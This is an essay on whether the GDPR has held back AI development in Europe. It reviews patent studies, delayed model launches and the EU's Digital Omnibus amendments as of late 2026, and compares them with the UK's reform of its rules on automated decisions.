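Most studies that measure AI directly do so by counting patents. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) and *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) both found that the GDPR reduced AI patenting. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, found no significant effect. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) found that the EU had outperformed the United States in AI patents.

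| Study | Patents | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 559,962 US patents on AI, from 48 countries, 2000–2019 | EU countries and countries with weaker privacy laws | 10.8 percent fewer AI patents in the EU |
| Frey and Presidente | Applications from 57 countries, 2010–2021 | Applicants more and less exposed to EU markets | Data-intensive AI down 1.5 percent, data-saving AI up 1.6 percent, total EU AI patenting down 1.1 percent |
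| Rydfors | AI patents, 2011–2021 | Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel | No significant effect |
| Tomić and Dragičević | 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office in all fields | The EU with the United States and other countries | No absolute decline after the GDPR |

The 10.8 percent figure is the largest of these effects and probably the least reliable. It comes from a business group's summary, the Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. Yoon and colleagues date the GDPR's influence from 2011, when EU institutions were discussing reform but the Commission had not yet proposed the law, because they reason that inventors respond to a policy when they first hear of it. The estimate therefore also includes the effects of anything else that set Europe apart after 2011, including the euro crisis, and only the last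 two years of data include any time when the GDPR applied.

Frey and Presidente's result matches the mechanism in the 2019 report more closely. If the GDPR makes data scarce, inventors should move towards data-saving methods, such as hand-written rules, synthetic data and techniques that adapt an existing model to a new task. Frey and Presidente found a slight shift towards these methods.

The two studies with more favorable results also have problems. Rydfors uses Israel as a comparison, but Yoon and colleagues exclude it because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević treat privacy technology as the field that the GDPR regulates and use AI patents to assess the AI Act, a separate law from 2024. The lack of an absolute decline in patenting is also weak evidence, since growth might have been faster without the GDPR.

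Patents are an imperfect measure because developers can keep a method secret or publish it without a patent. Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI startups instead and found that those with customers in Europe were more likely to have created a position or moved resources to deal with the GDPR. This shows that the GDPR placed a burden on startups, but not how much less AI they produced as a result.

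There is also some evidence that the GDPR encouraged investment in AI. Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found that large American financial companies with more European business invested more in machine learning. They argue that the GDPR forced these companies to organize their data, which AI also requires. Martin and von Grafenstein find the argument plausible but note that the sample had only eleven companies, all rich and based outside Europe.

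### Where Europe stands

Europe is far behind in developing AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organizations in 2024, 15 from Chinese organizations and three from European ones. Private investment in American AI companies was $109 billion that year. Sweden had the most in the EU, with $4.3 billion, followed by France with $2.6 billion and Germany with $2 billion.

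The best-known European developer of general-purpose language models is Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023. Investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Germany has DeepL, which specializes in translation, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Google DeepMind is based in London and works under a British data protection law that is still very similar to the GDPR.

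The gap in AI use is much smaller. According to Eurostat, 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The US Census Bureau put the American share at about 18 percent around the end of 2025, but its survey includes smaller businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Within the EU, the share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania. The GDPR applies in both countries, so most of that difference must have other causes.

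### Delayed launches

The GDPR's clearest effect on AI has been to delay or interrupt access to some products in Europe. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the Irish authority's request, and held back its AI assistant from Europe. Europeans got a text-only version in March 2025, about a year and a half after the assistant appeared in the United States, and Meta began training on their posts that May.

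*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, measures how common such delays are. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, appears to be the most important part of that regulation. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, was firmer in a statement to Markeviciute for *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), naming "primarily the GDPR" as the cause.

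The difference between the EU and the United Kingdom matters because their data protection laws are so similar. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, regulators cause part of the problem, and amending the text of the GDPR would not necessarily solve it.

Delays have also become rarer. The longest wait for a model that was the world's best at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which European developers could already build on through its programming interface. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models because of American export controls, and it restored them on 1 July.

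These delays support the prediction that the GDPR would make AI harder to deploy in Europe. They are weaker evidence that it held back European developers, who may even gain when an American competitor arrives late.

### Other explanations for the gap

Less funding is the most obvious explanation for Europe's lag in AI. Over the past decade, venture capital investment has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER, and American funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013. That is more than $60 billion a year, while the GDPR is estimated to have reduced American investment in the EU by $1.6 billion a year. The two amounts measure different things, but the GDPR's share of the funding gap is clearly small.

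Developers of large models also need computing power and electricity. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked and China had 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness.

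Another factor is the fragmented European market. *Band-Aids on Bureaucracy*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, gives the example of a French startup that wants to sell AI-driven legal services in Germany. Even if the startup complies with the GDPR, it faces German restrictions on legal services and may have to redesign its product. ECIPE thinks the GDPR does harm but expects little from reforming it alone.

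Tomić and Dragičević go further and estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development spending as a share of GDP. They attribute the rest to structural factors. Their estimate covers all regulation and the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether the GDPR held back AI, where personal data matter more than in most industries.

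The GDPR also binds foreign companies that serve Europeans, which reduces European companies' disadvantage but does not remove it. A company in Paris has to comply even when it trains a model on data about Americans, while a company in California can develop a product with American data, sell it at home and deal with the GDPR later. But this advantage is hard to quantify, and it did not stop Mistral from building competitive models.

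Direct estimates of the GDPR's effect on AI patents range from zero to about 11 percent. Patents differ from models, but if the GDPR had also reduced the number of notable European models by 11 percent, removing it would have added less than one to the three produced in 2024. The effect would have to be many times larger than anyone has measured to explain the gap. The best data end in 2021, and Martin and von Grafenstein consider it possible that the effect has grown since then.

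### Whether strict rules favor large companies

Many of the studies find that the GDPR hurts small and young companies most. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance software over more customers. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), a column on the patent research by Frey and Presidente, also reports that the GDPR strengthened the position of established firms in AI. CEPS's *We should revise the GDPR to unlock Europe’s digital future* (2025), a commentary from another Brussels think tank, concludes that small businesses should face lighter obligations and that it should be easier to train AI in Europe.

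Robin Berjon, a technologist who works on digital policy, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) that the Commission's proposal to loosen the rules would mostly benefit large foreign companies. The proposal would introduce new legal concepts, creating uncertainty that companies with big legal departments can handle better than their smaller European rivals. He also thinks the changes would redirect data flows in favor of companies that are already dominant.

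Both arguments can be right because they concern different rules. Cutting paperwork helps small companies most, while permission to reuse data helps companies that already have it. Canayaz and colleagues (2022) support this distinction with evidence from California, where a privacy law restricted trade in data. They found that companies with voice-based AI products did better under the law if they could collect plenty of data from their own customers. Chivot and Castro's proposal on reuse would make it easier for Meta to train on years of posts, but a startup without customers would have no data to reuse.

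## How far lawmakers have adopted the proposed reforms

By December 2026 the EU had not adopted any of the five amendments to the GDPR that Chivot and Castro proposed. National governments had agreed on a narrower set of changes, but the European Parliament had not yet taken a position on them. A separate law on health data comes close to one of the proposals, and the United Kingdom has relaxed its own rules on automated decisions.

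### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

In 2020 the Commission saw no need for a general revision of the GDPR, but concern about Europe's economy later changed its view. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that limits on storing and processing data were expensive to comply with and made it harder to build the large data sets that AI developers need. He also criticized the inconsistent way member states applied the GDPR. A year later he called for a radical simplification of the law and repeated the disputed estimate that it had raised the cost of data by 20 percent.

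Chivot and Castro made a similar argument about data five years before Draghi, but there is no sign that he or the Commission drew on their report.

According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and promised that the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029. It said it did not intend to weaken protections, but it had not carried out an impact assessment. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note to national ambassadors, acknowledges that many governments complained about this, especially where the GDPR changes could affect fundamental rights.

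Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the proposal. Each adopts its own position before they negotiate a final text.

### Legitimate interest as a basis for AI

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which controllers could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI "where appropriate". They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, particularly children's, and would need consent wherever another law explicitly required it. They would also have to minimize the data they selected for training, prevent the model from disclosing data it had retained, and give people an unconditional right to object. Under the existing right to object, in Article 21, a controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue.

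The EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI in 2024, so Article 88c would mostly have turned guidance into law. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, considered this a real gain because legal uncertainty had hindered European AI. But Article 88c would not have removed the obstacle that most concerned Chivot and Castro, because the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation, would still apply. The online lender could cite Article 88c as its legal basis for training on old loans, but it would still have to show that training was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the data.

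The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that unintentionally end up in a training set. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's outputs. This would change the law more than Article 88c, because Article 9 has no exception designed for AI training.

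In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, published a joint opinion on the proposal. They supported the legitimate-interest provision if lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. They opposed a change that would have treated data as non-personal for any company that could not reasonably identify the people concerned. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

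The governments were initially more cautious than the data protection authorities. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that special rules for AI would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. Chivot and Castro had used the same principle in 2019 to argue against special duties for algorithms. The Council rejected Article 88c in an April draft. The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, deleted the article and moved much of its content into recital 33a, but left out the unconditional right to object. The Council kept the exception for sensitive data but limited it to "incidental and residual" processing and excluded data that people enter in prompts.

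Recitals are not binding, so the change would have left developers roughly where they were before the Omnibus, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *A view from Brussels* suggested when reports of the deletion first appeared. Supporters of reform were disappointed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticized the Council for leaving much of the reform to recitals and EDPB guidance while expanding the EDPB's mandate. It argued more broadly that changing the GDPR's text would achieve little without changing how authorities enforce it. That fits the finding that AI companies delay more releases in the EU than in the United Kingdom, even though the two have very similar laws.

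The Council planned to settle its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the Irish presidency, which began in July, the AI provision returned to the articles as Article 88bis. Ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October. After technical talks on issues including trade secrets, a German concern, they agreed on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

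The privacy organization noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the result "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI", including the use of old chats and of data about people who were never a company's customers. noyb also expects large American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data. The Council added references to Article 21 on the right to object and Article 24 on controllers' general responsibilities, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

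Irish ministers defended the agreement. Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, said it would reduce administrative burdens "while maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". Thomas Byrne, the minister of state for European affairs, expected lower compliance costs and more innovation.

Noyb probably overstates how far the Council went. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, writes that Article 6 remains the legal basis and that people can object. Companies would therefore still have to meet the usual conditions for legitimate interest. But noyb is right that a reference to Article 21 adds no new protection. Such a reference also gives people less than the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

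Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb names Germany as a supporter of the AI provision. Both accounts may be correct, because the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the missing impact assessment.

### Automated decisions

The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22. Its version would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them under the three existing exceptions (contract, legal authorization and explicit consent). This part of the rewrite would probably have changed little, since the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

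The Commission also proposed a more important change, to the contract exception. Under the official guidelines, a company will struggle to show that an automated decision is necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. The Commission wanted the exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The online lender could then automate its refusals even if loan officers could make them. It would still have to offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it, because the Commission kept that safeguard.

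The Council of the EU's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dropped the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR in February. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organizations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which counted Article 22 among the "core structural elements" of the GDPR that the Commission would have changed.

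The Council's May draft took a position between the two. It restored the wording of a right and kept the three exceptions and the safeguards. But recital 38 adopted the Commission's point about contracts, so a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company would have to choose the least intrusive. White's summary of the October position mentions no further change to the rules on automated decisions.

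Chivot and Castro wanted to abolish the general right to human review, but neither the Commission nor the Council has proposed doing so. The change to the contract exception would let more companies automate decisions, but they would still have to pay for the manual process that Chivot and Castro considered wasteful.

### What happens next in Parliament

Rudl reports that Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of the year, a deadline this one will miss.

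Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb judged 248 of those from the European People's Party, the largest group, to weaken privacy. Although noyb is an advocacy group, its assessment suggests that Parliament could still restore some of what the Council removed. But other political groups want stronger safeguards, so the final text could also be less favorable to AI developers than the Council's.

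### The five reforms in turn

| Proposal in 2019 | Status in the EU, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An advisory body authorizes public-interest processing | Partly adopted, for health data only |
| Companies may reuse their data if the risk is minimal | Not proposed in this form, though the Omnibus would ease reuse for research |
| No general right to human review, and technology-neutral duties | Not proposed, though the Omnibus would make the contract exception easier to use |
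| Basic explanations are enough | Not proposed, and the Court of Justice requires more |
| Harm and culpability determine fines | Not proposed |

The closest match to the first proposal is the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025. Companies, researchers and public bodies will be able to apply to a health data access body for a permit to use health records for purposes such as scientific research and training and testing algorithms. Hospitals and other record holders will have to supply the records. Permit holders will work on them in a secure computing environment, usually after anything that identifies patients has been removed. They may not try to identify anyone, or use the data for advertising or for decisions that harm patients, such as refusing them insurance. Patients can opt out of having their records used in this way.

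A project like the Royal Free Hospital's kidney tool, which Wallace and Castro discussed in 2018, could plausibly qualify for such a permit. But Chivot and Castro wanted one independent body to authorize processing across the EU in several fields, including education and the environment. The health regulation covers only one field, fixes the permitted purposes in advance, and relies on separate access bodies in each country. Most of its rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, so nobody can yet measure their effect on AI. A permit system can also hinder research. Finland already uses a central permit authority for health data, and researchers there have blamed the national law for slowing work with medical registries.

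The Omnibus would clarify that reusing data for scientific research is always compatible with the purpose for which a controller first collected it, provided the controller applies suitable safeguards. The Commission's definition of research included technological development with a commercial aim. In May the Council narrowed it to independent work that contributes to general knowledge and produces verifiable, transparent results. A lender building a private scoring model would be unlikely to qualify. Neither version uses Chivot and Castro's test of minimal risk.

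The Commission's narrower definition of personal data might have done more for AI developers than the 2019 proposal on reuse. Chivot and Castro would have allowed reuse only within the same controller, whereas the new definition could have freed companies from the GDPR when they received records from others and could not identify anyone in them. The Council rejected the new definition. In its May draft, it asked the EDPB to explain how companies can pseudonymize data, replacing names and other identifiers with codes, so that recipients cannot identify people. Wallace and Castro had asked for such guidelines in 2018.

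The Omnibus would not reduce what companies have to explain about automated decisions. The Commission proposed to excuse some low-risk businesses from informing customers about data use, but not if they take such decisions. It also proposed letting controllers refuse requests from people who use their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect explanations indirectly, because a refused borrower also uses that right to ask for the reasons. Turki (2026) writes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a report on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, and Uber drivers have used access requests to defend theirs. In May the Council limited refusals to requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, including those where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example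 because the person offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts up to May amended Article 83, which governs fines. Courts and EDPB guidelines will therefore continue to determine how far harm and culpability affect a fine. In October the Council added a requirement for the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. That report might lead to lighter duties later.

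### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of three exceptions. Stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data.

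The British government removed most of the prohibition on automated decisions but kept human review. Companies must inform people about these decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore rely on its legitimate interest to refuse loans automatically, but it still needs employees who can review the refusals. Chivot and Castro wanted to remove the general right to review and apply any remaining safeguards equally to human decisions, but the British safeguards still apply only to automated ones.

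The British reform answers one of Chivot and Castro's complaints, since companies no longer have to worry about whether automation is necessary for a contract. Their objection to the cost of a second, manual process remains. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, so data can still flow freely from the EU to Britain. The Commission evidently did not consider the looser rule on automated decisions a reason to restrict those transfers.

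Nobody appears to have measured how the new articles have affected AI or the people subject to automated decisions. The government forecast that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but that includes unrelated measures such as digital identity services. GovAI's comparison of delayed AI releases ends in May 2026, less than four months after the change, and does not cover automated decisions. A more direct test would compare how often British and EU lenders automate refusals, how many applicants ask for a review, and how often the reviewer changes the result.
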